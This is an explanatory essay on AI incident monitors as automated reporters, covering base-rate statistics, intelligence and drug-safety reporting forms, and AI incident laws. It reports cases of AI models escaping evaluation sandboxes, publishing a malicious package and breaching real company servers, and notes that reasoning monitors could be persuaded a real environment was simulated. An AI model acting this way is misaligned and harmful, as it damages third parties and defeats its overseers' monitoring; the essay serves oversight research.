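# Incident escalation reports from AI monitoring systems and the reliability of automated reporters

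## What is an escalation report, and what changes when a machine writes it?

An escalation report is a message about a possible incident, sent to someone with authority to investigate it or act on it. A nurse who writes up a suspected drug error files one, and so does a bank clerk who reports an odd transfer. AI companies now produce such reports with monitors, which are automated systems that read records of what AI models and their users do and flag possible incidents. An incident might be a user assembling instructions for a weapon, or a model breaking into a computer without permission. Many monitors are language models. A monitor is an automated reporter if its output is sent to people as the report, and those people have to decide how much to trust it.

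In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that common terms and validated methods for monitoring were only beginning to appear, and that how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring was still an open question.

### From record to finding

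Monitoring starts from a record, usually the saved transcript of a conversation or of an agent's run. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, calling tools such as a browser or an email program.) *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three components: which part of the record it receives, when it makes a judgment, and how it scores suspicion. In the paper's tests, the score runs from 1 to 10. The monitor flags the record when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more incidents and raises more false alarms, so the choice depends partly on how many flags people have time to check.

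A flag is a mark that no one has checked yet. Its timing also matters. In one test transcript, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 comes before there is any sign of wrongdoing, and a flag at message 71 is correct but too late to stop the theft.

A real case from July 2026 shows the later steps. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to find secret text on another machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Nobody at Anthropic had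 noticed, although the evidence was in the transcript.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. The search found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, before it had confirmed any incidents. A flag becomes an escalation when it reaches somebody who can act on it, sometimes before there is proof. Reviewers then check what the transcript alone cannot show, such as whether an address belongs to a real company. By the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified the organisations affected. The two it was able to reach had not detected anything.

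A confirmed finding can still be incomplete. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of the OpenAI breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting its security data raised the first alarm. The company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis established that an autonomous agent had broken in, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, although it did not yet know whose agent was responsible.

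### Basis, sources and track record

A recipient who cannot redo the investigation needs to know three things about a report. One is its basis, meaning what the reporter observed or was told, as distinct from what it inferred. In July, for example, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Anthropic inferred that belief from the model's written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation.

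In September Anthropic withdrew the claim. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points inside it. Stronger signs of a real environment did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous. The company concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The model had still written that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic no longer stood by what it had inferred from this. A reader of the July account would have had trouble discounting the inference without also discounting the observation.

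A report's sources are where its basis came from, such as a network log, a user's complaint, another monitor, or the words of the model under suspicion. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A log of network connections contains no such argument. Agreement from a second source therefore counts for more when that source's errors have different causes, which is what independent corroboration means. For example, OpenAI saw the attack leaving its systems and Hugging Face saw it arriving, and Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reports that OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity separately from Hugging Face, before the two companies made contact.

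The last item is the reporter's track record, meaning how often its past reports proved right and how many real incidents it missed. The second count is easy to forget because missed incidents produce no report. All three incidents from Anthropic's July search held up, but in August the company found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding all four again is a real but small test, and it cannot count incidents that both searches would miss.

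### Why most flags about rare events are false

A track record consists of a few rates, which an invented example can define. Suppose a company's monitor reads 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain real incidents. The base rate, the share of transcripts that contain real incidents, is 1 in 100,000. The monitor's recall, the share of real incidents that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, is 0.1%.

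This monitor's precision, the share of its flags that turn out to be real, is 0.9%, even though its figures sound very good. It flags 90 of the 100 real incidents and 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless transcripts, which is about 10,000, so 90 of its roughly 10,090 flags are real.

If a second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false flags remain, and precision rises to 45%. People then review the remaining flags, and they also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test set for AI agents that investigate security alerts, gives a baseline for experienced human analysts, who recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The last row shows the result if reviewers here performed at the middle of those ranges.

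| Stage | Real incidents left | Harmless records left | Share that is real | Likelihood ratio of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | – |
| Monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| Second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% | 90 |
| Human review | about 71 | about 25 | 74% | 3.5 |

Each step raises precision but lowers recall. By the end, the steps have filtered out 29 of the 100 real incidents, and about a quarter of the cases that reviewers upheld are still false alarms.

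The last column gives a more convenient way to do the same sum. Bayes' rule says how a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write it once for "this is an incident" and once for "this is not", divide one by the other, and the shared denominator cancels. What remains is the odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the incident is real than if it is not. For a monitor's flag, it equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds before the flag are about 1 to 100,000, so the odds after it are about 900 to 100,000, a probability of 0.9%. The second check multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which gives 0.81 to 1, a probability of 45%. One flag from this monitor is therefore strong evidence, but the incident is still improbable after it because the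 prior odds were so low.

The multiplication is valid only if the 1% describes how the second check performs on the first monitor's false flags. These are harmless transcripts that look like incidents, so they are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, and a second check tested on ordinary traffic will seem better than it is.

This problem is already known in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small installation with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each touching ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. The false-positive rate is the limiting factor, as it is in the example above. Perfect recall would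 raise the monitor's precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while reaching 50% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 110,000.

A precision figure means little without the base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detectors of failed agent runs, on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. For one detector with 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the paper calculates that precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate, since misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it.

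### How a machine differs from a human reporter

Rates like these apply to human informants too, at least in principle, but in practice a human informant files only a handful of reports because writing them takes effort. That effort doesn't limit a monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that at a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 false alarms. Operators therefore have to filter heavily. According to AI News, OpenAI's internal monitor read tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people. Sending more may even do harm. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), every escalation tires the reviewer a little and makes them more likely to approve without looking, so beyond some point, escalating more makes the whole system less safe. The paper did not measure real reviewers.

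A company can also copy a monitor, or replace it overnight. Ten people who separately report the same thing provide much stronger evidence than one person, but ten copies of a monitor reading the same transcript provide little more than one copy. If a copy always returns the same score as the original, it confirms every true flag and every false one, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a flag is true. When a company replaces a monitor, the name stays the same but the reporter changes. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on prompt injection, an attack that hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one 99% of the time. For monitors that judged the content of the conversation, the figure was 52%, barely better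 than chance. A track record therefore applies only to one configuration (the model, its instructions, what it sees of the record, and its threshold), and changing any of these puts the track record in doubt.

Nobody can hold a monitor to account either. In *Machine Testimony*, a study of machine evidence in American law, Roth (2017) observes that courts test human witnesses by oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, none of which suits a machine. A machine has no character for dishonesty, but it can still mislead because its designers built it to, because its output is ambiguous, or because it analysed the event wrongly. Roth argues that calling the programmer as the witness instead doesn't solve this, since the programmer never saw the event. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with information conveyed by animals, because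 cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in either. People are blamed instead for a bad or missing report. Anthropic had to answer when a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July had gone undetected for roughly three months.

The advantage of a machine is that its operator can test it repeatedly on cases with known answers. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts and evaluated 17 monitor configurations. Nobody could test a police informant or ward nurse on that many cases, and most human sources never accumulate enough checked reports for anyone to estimate a likelihood ratio. An operator can estimate one for a new monitor before it files its first real report. That estimate will probably be too favorable, though. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate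 real safety, because attackers outside the laboratory can always try something that the test set lacks. The false-positive rate also carries over to real use only if the harmless transcripts in the test resemble the ones that real users and agents produce.

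## How do reporting forms in other fields make people state their basis and sources?

Before AI companies did, other fields needed a way to write down uncertain reports for people who cannot check them. Intelligence services grade the source and the claim separately. Drug regulators record who judged that a drug caused a reaction, and how. US banks explain a suspicion in prose. For some years, software security teams multiplied a severity score by a number for their confidence in the report.

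### Intelligence: one grade for the source, another for the claim

British naval intelligence developed the best-known grading scheme, called the Admiralty scale or the NATO scale, during the Second World War. An evaluator gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for its credibility. A grade of B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. The definitions below paraphrase STANAG 2511, a NATO standard from January 2003, as reproduced by Dragos.

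| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases | 2 | Probably true: independence is not certain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
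| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: unreliable more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: used before, and deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
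| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual of intelligence procedures, tells evaluators to rate the source (with a letter) and the claim (with a number) independently, since a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the letter is a rough guide to the likelihood ratio of a report from this source, while the number reflects how well the claim fits everything else that is known. If an evaluator lowers the number because the source is poor, a reader who sees D4 will discount the claim twice for the same weakness. In practice, analysts tend to give matching ratings such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they don't judge the source and the claim separately.

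The meaning of a 1 has also changed. In the 2003 standard, it means that another source has confirmed the claim. In the AJP-2.1 table, which comes from a later draft, it is labelled "completely credible", so readers can no longer tell from a 1 that a second source exists.

F and E are easy to confuse because both sit at the bottom of the list. People give an E to a source they have used and learned not to trust, and an F to one that nobody has used yet, which might turn out to deserve an A or an E. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-22.9* (2012), a manual on open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public information), gives every first-time source an F and warns that this does not make the source unreliable. People know that a report from an E source tells them little or nothing, so its likelihood ratio is near 1, whereas the ratio for an F source is unknown. Every newly installed monitor starts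 at F, and an old one arguably returns there when the company changes its model or instructions.

The same Army manual also lets the grade for a source affect the grade for its claim. Its credibility scale runs to 8, with extra grades for misinformation and deception, and a claim from a first-time source gets an 8, "cannot be judged". Read literally, this applies even if others have already confirmed the claim.

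New sources also cause a larger difficulty. In *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues object that the NATO scheme assumes a fairly small set of sources whose reliability someone can track, with few newcomers. They point out that nobody can infer anything if every item is rated F6. They consider it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect, since people can usually estimate a source's quality indirectly. A company that replaces its monitors every few months is close to the situation they describe.

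### What a letter leaves out

The letters A to E summarise a source's past success, but the NATO standard gives no figures for them. Ulicny and colleagues mention a military data-exchange model, JC3IEDM, that defines a "not usually reliable" source as one that is right less than 70% of the time.

This definition works badly for rare events, because a good source that reports on them can get the same grade as a poor source. The invented monitor whose flags had a likelihood ratio of 900 would get a D or an E, because only 0.9% of them were real. After the second check, when 45% of the flags were real, the grade would still be a D.

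Neither missed incidents nor the difficulty of the claims affects the letter. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly says that a man is in a café with one who correctly says that an army is preparing to invade a country. On a simple count of true statements, the two are equally reliable.

When information comes from a sensor, NATO's AJP-2.1 bases the rating partly on what is known about the accuracy of that sensor system. For example, engineers can measure a radar set's errors on a test range before it has produced any intelligence. A company could grade a monitor in the same way with seeded tests, which place known examples of incidents in the monitored stream to see whether the monitor catches them. The 2003 definitions would still rate a monitor F if it had only been tested this way, because they tie every other letter to past use.

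### Grading an invented report

Suppose a company installed a monitor three weeks ago, and nobody has checked any of its flags yet. The monitor reports, "The backup agent uploaded 2 GB to an unknown outside address in order to steal customer data." The agent normally writes its backups to the company's own storage.

NATO's rules, as Ulicny and colleagues quote them, call for evaluating each item of information separately where possible, not just the report as a whole. The message contains two items, the upload and its purpose. Both get the letter F for source reliability because the monitor has no track record.

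The upload gets a 4 because sending data to an outside address conflicts with the agent's established behaviour. F4 looks like a reason to ignore the message, which is a weakness of the scale for AI monitoring. NATO wrote the definitions for targets whose habits analysts had studied, where a departure from habit counts against a report. A monitor is meant to find departures from normal behaviour, so many of its most important reports will get a 4 or a 5. The low rating correctly reflects that such events are improbable beforehand, but it should not count as evidence that this particular report is wrong.

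In the morning, an engineer finds the same upload in the firewall's log. The firewall recorded the traffic without reading the agent's transcript, so its log independently corroborates the report of the upload, which is now rated F1. The letter stays F because one confirmed report is not enough to change it.

The log doesn't show why the agent sent the data, and the agent may have been following a faulty configuration file. The claim of theft is graded F6 because nobody has earlier information about this agent's purposes to compare it with. A single grade for the whole message would have hidden either how strong the evidence for the upload is or how weak the claim of theft is.

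If a second copy of the monitor then reads the same transcript and sends the same message, neither number should change, because a rating of 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source. NATO warns of a similar problem, circular reporting, in which several units pass on one source's report and it comes back looking like several reports.

### Intelligence: describing the source in words

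US intelligence agencies also have to describe their sources in prose when they publish finished analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued it in 2015. The directive requires a numbered citation wherever a specific judgment depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original source available in usable form, which discourages analysts from citing a summary of a report when they could cite the report itself.

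The citation comes with a source descriptor, a short passage on whatever affects the quality of that one source. The directive lists possible factors, including accuracy and completeness, the age of the information, technical details of how the agency collected it, and the source's access, motivation, bias and expertise. It also lists possible denial and deception, meaning that someone may have hidden or faked what the source saw. For an AI monitor, that factor would cover the words of the model under suspicion, and a good descriptor would make clear to the recipient when the monitor had relied on them.

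For intelligence reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must note and explain the change. The rule protects caveats, which otherwise tend to get lost as a report passes between offices.

The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement about the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgments, and where they meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. A companion directive, number 203, requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*.

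Two of the directive's provisions would suit an AI company. If a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, an agency can publish its analysis without it, but must reissue the analysis with its sources within 30 days. If a source is likely to disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The directive's examples include the transcript of a chat session.

Under another provision of the directive, agencies remove the sourcing information before they release a product to the public, so outsiders see the judgment without its basis. Even inside the agencies, the directive does not require a count of how often a source has been right, and an analyst can describe the source's accuracy in a phrase.

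### Drug safety: who judged the cause, and how

E2B(R3), the standard report for cases where a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, has separate entries for the illness, which is an observation, and the claim that the medicine caused it, which is an inference. Drug companies and regulators use it to send each other individual case reports electronically. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules.

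A valid report needs at least four things:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- an adverse event or reaction
- a suspect drug

The minimum is deliberately low. A patient's initials, age or sex can be enough to make the patient identifiable, and a reporter's profession can be enough for the reporter. A report is "valid" if a real case seems to exist and someone can begin to assess it, whether or not the drug caused the harm. AI monitoring could use a similar minimum. A message that "a model may have behaved deceptively" would not meet it, because it doesn't identify a run, a reporter or a particular event.

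E2B(R3) has a code for the reporter's qualification, with five values that all describe people: physician, pharmacist, other health professional, lawyer, and consumer or other non-health professional. If a consumer reported the event, another entry records whether a health professional later confirmed it. The form uses qualification in place of a track record. A regulator may reasonably expect a physician to recognise liver failure more reliably than a lawyer would, but the form doesn't record how often that physician's earlier reports proved correct.

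The form also records the reaction in the reporter's own words, next to a standard term from a medical dictionary. Anyone who doubts the choice of term can check it against the original description.

The entries on causation are the most useful model for AI incident reports. For each pairing of a drug with a reaction, the sender can record:

1. the source of the assessment, such as the reporting doctor, the company or a regulator
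2. the method, such as an expert's overall judgment or a scoring algorithm
3. the result

A report can repeat the three entries, so it can hold several assessments that disagree. A doctor might conclude from experience that the drug caused a rash. The company might use the Naranjo scale, which totals points from the answers to ten questions, and conclude that the link is doubtful. The regulator receives both conclusions and the method behind each.

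On a form like E2B(R3), Anthropic's withdrawn claim that Claude believed it was in a simulation would have been entered as the result of an assessment, with Anthropic as the source and a reading of Claude's written reasoning as the method. To withdraw the claim, Anthropic would have amended only that assessment and left the entries for what Claude did and wrote unchanged.

The form covers corroboration in less detail. It includes the case numbers that other senders have used, which helps regulators notice when a hospital and a company have both reported the same patient, so they don't mistake the reports for two separate cases.

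### Finance: from alert to narrative

US banks face a problem much closer to an AI company's, because their reports often begin with software. When a bank suspects that transactions above a certain value involve crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Investigators can search these reports.

A suspicious activity report has many boxes, but the bank makes its argument in the written narrative. FinCEN's 2003 guidance on the narrative tells banks to cover who did it, what they used, when and where it happened, why it is suspicious, and how it worked. Most of these are observations, but the "why" is an inference, and the guidance expects banks to support it by comparing the activity with what is normal for that kind of customer. Cash deposits of $9,000 on four successive days might be ordinary for a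 restaurant but strange for a retired teacher. A bank that writes only "unusual cash activity" leaves out the comparison that supports its conclusion.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US banking regulators coordinate their inspections, gives guidance on automated alerts in its examination manual. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. According to the manual, an automated alert does not count as that first detection, because monitoring systems also flag many legitimate transactions. The 30 days begin only when the bank has made an appropriate review and decided that the activity is suspicious. Under the manual, banks are also expected to do this review promptly.

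In AI monitoring terms, the bank's alert is a flag and the filed report is an escalation report. A person judges the alert before the bank files a report, and the bank is responsible for the result. This process works well for money laundering, where investigators can often use old records. It works much less well when an AI agent is in the middle of stealing data, because 30 days is far too long to wait and even a few minutes may be too long.

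The bank doesn't have to include the alert system's error rates in the report. The manual expects banks to test their filtering rules and thresholds periodically and to have the system independently validated, so a bank may have good evidence of the system's reliability. That evidence stays in the bank's files, where its examiners can see it, but the investigator who reads the narrative may not know whether the alert came from a system that is right half the time or one time in a hundred. A narrative should mention earlier reports the bank filed about the same person, but these don't show how often the bank's suspicions have proved correct.

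### Software security: a confidence number that disappeared

Security teams rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, one input was Report Confidence, which CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* defines as confidence that the flaw exists and that the known technical details are credible.

Report Confidence had three substantive values. "Unknown" was for reports of a harmful effect whose cause was unclear or disputed, such as a crash nobody could reproduce. "Reasonable" meant that researchers had published significant details and could verify at least one effect, but were not sure of the root cause. "Confirmed" required detailed reports, a working reproduction, source code others could check, or an admission by the software's author or vendor. The values were based on the evidence for the claim, not on the reporter's identity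 or past accuracy.

The value then became a multiplier. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula:

temporal score = base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence, rounded up to one decimal place

The base score measures how severe the flaw itself is. It was multiplied by Report Confidence and by two other factors, which reflect whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available. Report Confidence was 1 for "Confirmed", 0.96 for "Reasonable" and 0.92 for "Unknown". With the other two factors at 1, a base score of 9.8 fell to 9.5 for "Reasonable" and 9.1 for "Unknown". Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, so a flaw that might not exist could still be rated critical.

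An 8% reduction is too small to represent real doubt about whether a flaw exists. If a report had a one-in-ten chance of being true, multiplying severity by probability would give a score of about 1. That would also be misleading, because a possible catastrophe would look the same as a confirmed nuisance. A single number cannot convey both how severe a flaw would be and how likely it is to exist.

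Version 3.1 also had a "Not Defined" value, which was worth 1, the same as "Confirmed". A team that left the entry blank therefore got the same score as one that had reproduced the flaw. The NATO scale gives an F to a source that nobody can assess, so the reader can see that its reliability is unknown.

FIRST dropped Report Confidence from version 4.0 of its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published in November 2023. This version groups its metrics into Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. It keeps only one of the three inputs that adjusted the base score in version 3.1, the one about attack code, which is now Exploit Maturity in the Threat group. The Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score, so they would have been a sensible place for a statement of confidence, but FIRST did not include one. Leaving confidence out makes the score easier to interpret,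 since it describes how bad a flaw is, assuming the flaw exists. Readers have to look outside the score to learn how well established the flaw is.

### Forms and machine reporters

None of these forms was designed for a machine that writes and sends its own reports. NATO's rule for sensors is the closest of the older ones, but an officer still grades the measurement that a sensor supplies. The *Admiralty Scale* tag set turns each letter and number grade into a machine-readable label, but the label's reliability still depends on the judgment used to assign the grade.

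The US intelligence agencies' Standard 206-01 applies Directive 206 to public and commercial information. ODNI revised the standard in December 2024, and Federal News Network reports that it now covers the citation of AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research explains that the standard treats AI tools as sources. The relevant details include the version and prompt for a generative model, and the accuracy rate and the analyst's chosen confidence threshold for a system that identifies objects in images. Zubic's compliance checklist in *ICS 206–01* adds precision and recall.

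These details come close to identifying a single configuration of a monitor, and a track record has to belong to a single configuration. The standard's own example is much less detailed. Mason quotes its sample descriptor for generative AI in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*. It gives the platform's name and the prompt, which requested a report on Beijing. A reader could use this to repeat the request, but not to learn how often the platform is wrong. The standard is also written for cases where a human analyst chose to use the AI's output and wrote the citation. When a monitor sends its report directly, someone must have prepared the source description beforehand.

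The table compares what each form records. The track record column has the fewest entries. No form requires a count of how often the source was right or has a place to record incidents the source missed.

| Form | Observation | Inference | Source | Track record | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO scale | Each item graded separately where possible | No separate grade | Letter from A to F | Summarised in the letter, without figures | A 1 means confirmed by another source (2003 wording) |
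| Directive 206 | Citation to the most original usable source | Kept apart from information under Directive 203 | Descriptor covering access, motive, bias and similar factors | Accuracy can be described, but no count is required | Summary of which sources agree or conflict |
| E2B(R3) | Reaction in the reporter's words, plus a standard term | Who assessed causation, by what method, with what result | Reporter's qualification | None | Confirmation by a health professional; case numbers that expose duplicates |
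| Suspicious activity report | Who, what, when, where and how | Why the activity is suspicious | The bank that files it | None for the bank or its alert system | No dedicated entry; any support goes in the narrative |
| CVSS 3.1 Report Confidence | Merged with inference in one value | Merged with observation | None | None | "Confirmed" can rest on reproduction, source code or the vendor's admission |
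| CVSS 4.0 | No confidence entry | No confidence entry | None | None | None |

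## What do AI incident laws and forms ask about how an incident was found?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. The laws specify in detail how much harm an incident must cause and how quickly the developer must report it, but include much less about how the developer found out. In California, a report can be complete without showing whether the developer learned of the incident from an injured person, an engineer reading logs, or a monitor's flag that nobody had checked.

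### California's four items

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train the largest models must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what the office's reporting mechanism must include:

1. the date of the incident
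2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a model

A developer doesn't have to explain how it detected the incident, what evidence supports the report, how sure it is, or whether a person has checked. For example, a company could write that on 3 March, during internal use, a model deceived its developer to switch off monitoring, which greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. That would cover all four required items, whether an engineer spent a week reconstructing the event from logs or a monitor inferred the deception from one transcript.

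The four items are a minimum, so the office could add a question about detection without a change in the law. Cal OES's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public but doesn't list the form's questions. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect early design choices, including how to triage this information, to shape California's approach for years.

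SB 53 does require large developers to describe elsewhere, in a published safety framework, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An official could look up the general approach there, but the framework need not show which monitor produced a particular report or how often that monitor is wrong.

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
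- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last category can apply before anyone suffers harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to opponents partly by narrowing some categories to incidents that result in harm.

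OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 therefore fell outside the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the breach to be below the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is stronger, because the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers tests designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

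Proposals from OpenAI and Governor Gavin Newsom may soon change the law. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would expand incident reporting and add independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

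### New York, the EU and the OECD

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but starts the reporting deadline at a different point. Developers must report to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of forming a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (IAPP, *The new frontier*). The duty isn't in force yet; the evaluation organisation METR (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027 and lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

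New York's regulators will also have more room to shape reports than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act lets them make rules directly, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines under the Act's Article 73, which depend on the type of harm.

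| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident it has discovered | 15 days |
| SB 53, emergencies | A critical safety incident it has discovered to pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident it reasonably believes occurred | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
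| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

The European Commission has drafted templates for these reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the templates have separate entries for the dates an incident started, ended and was detected. An official can use these to work out how long the incident went unnoticed. That is useful evidence about a company's monitoring, but it doesn't identify what detected the incident.

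The Commission also asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The definitive root cause can wait for a final report. The word "likely" allows for doubt about the cause, but the first question assumes that something went wrong, which may be false if the report is based on an unchecked flag.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic make, gives companies a way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, including incident reporting. A company can decline to sign, as Meta has, but METR notes that it must then show compliance by other adequate means. Sidhu and colleagues draw partly on the code for their guideline that companies should preserve outside information that helped them identify or corroborate an incident, such as user reports and news coverage. The guideline doesn't oblige companies to pass this information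 on.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a common reporting framework in 2025 as a benchmark for different countries and industries. It covers causation in more detail than the Commission's templates. Reporters indicate whether the AI system directly caused the harm or only contributed to it, and can select more specific factors such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance on the system. They also describe how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted.

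Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's and OECD's approaches with one from a research centre at Georgetown University. They grouped the common elements under timelines, the systems involved, causality and impact. The only detail about detection in their comparison is its date.

### When does a flag count as knowledge?

SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident, but doesn't define that word. In its synopsis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrongly counts the 15 days from the incident itself, though it gives the correct wording later in the same document. If the synopsis were right, a report on an incident that went unnoticed for three months would be overdue before anyone at the company knew about the incident.

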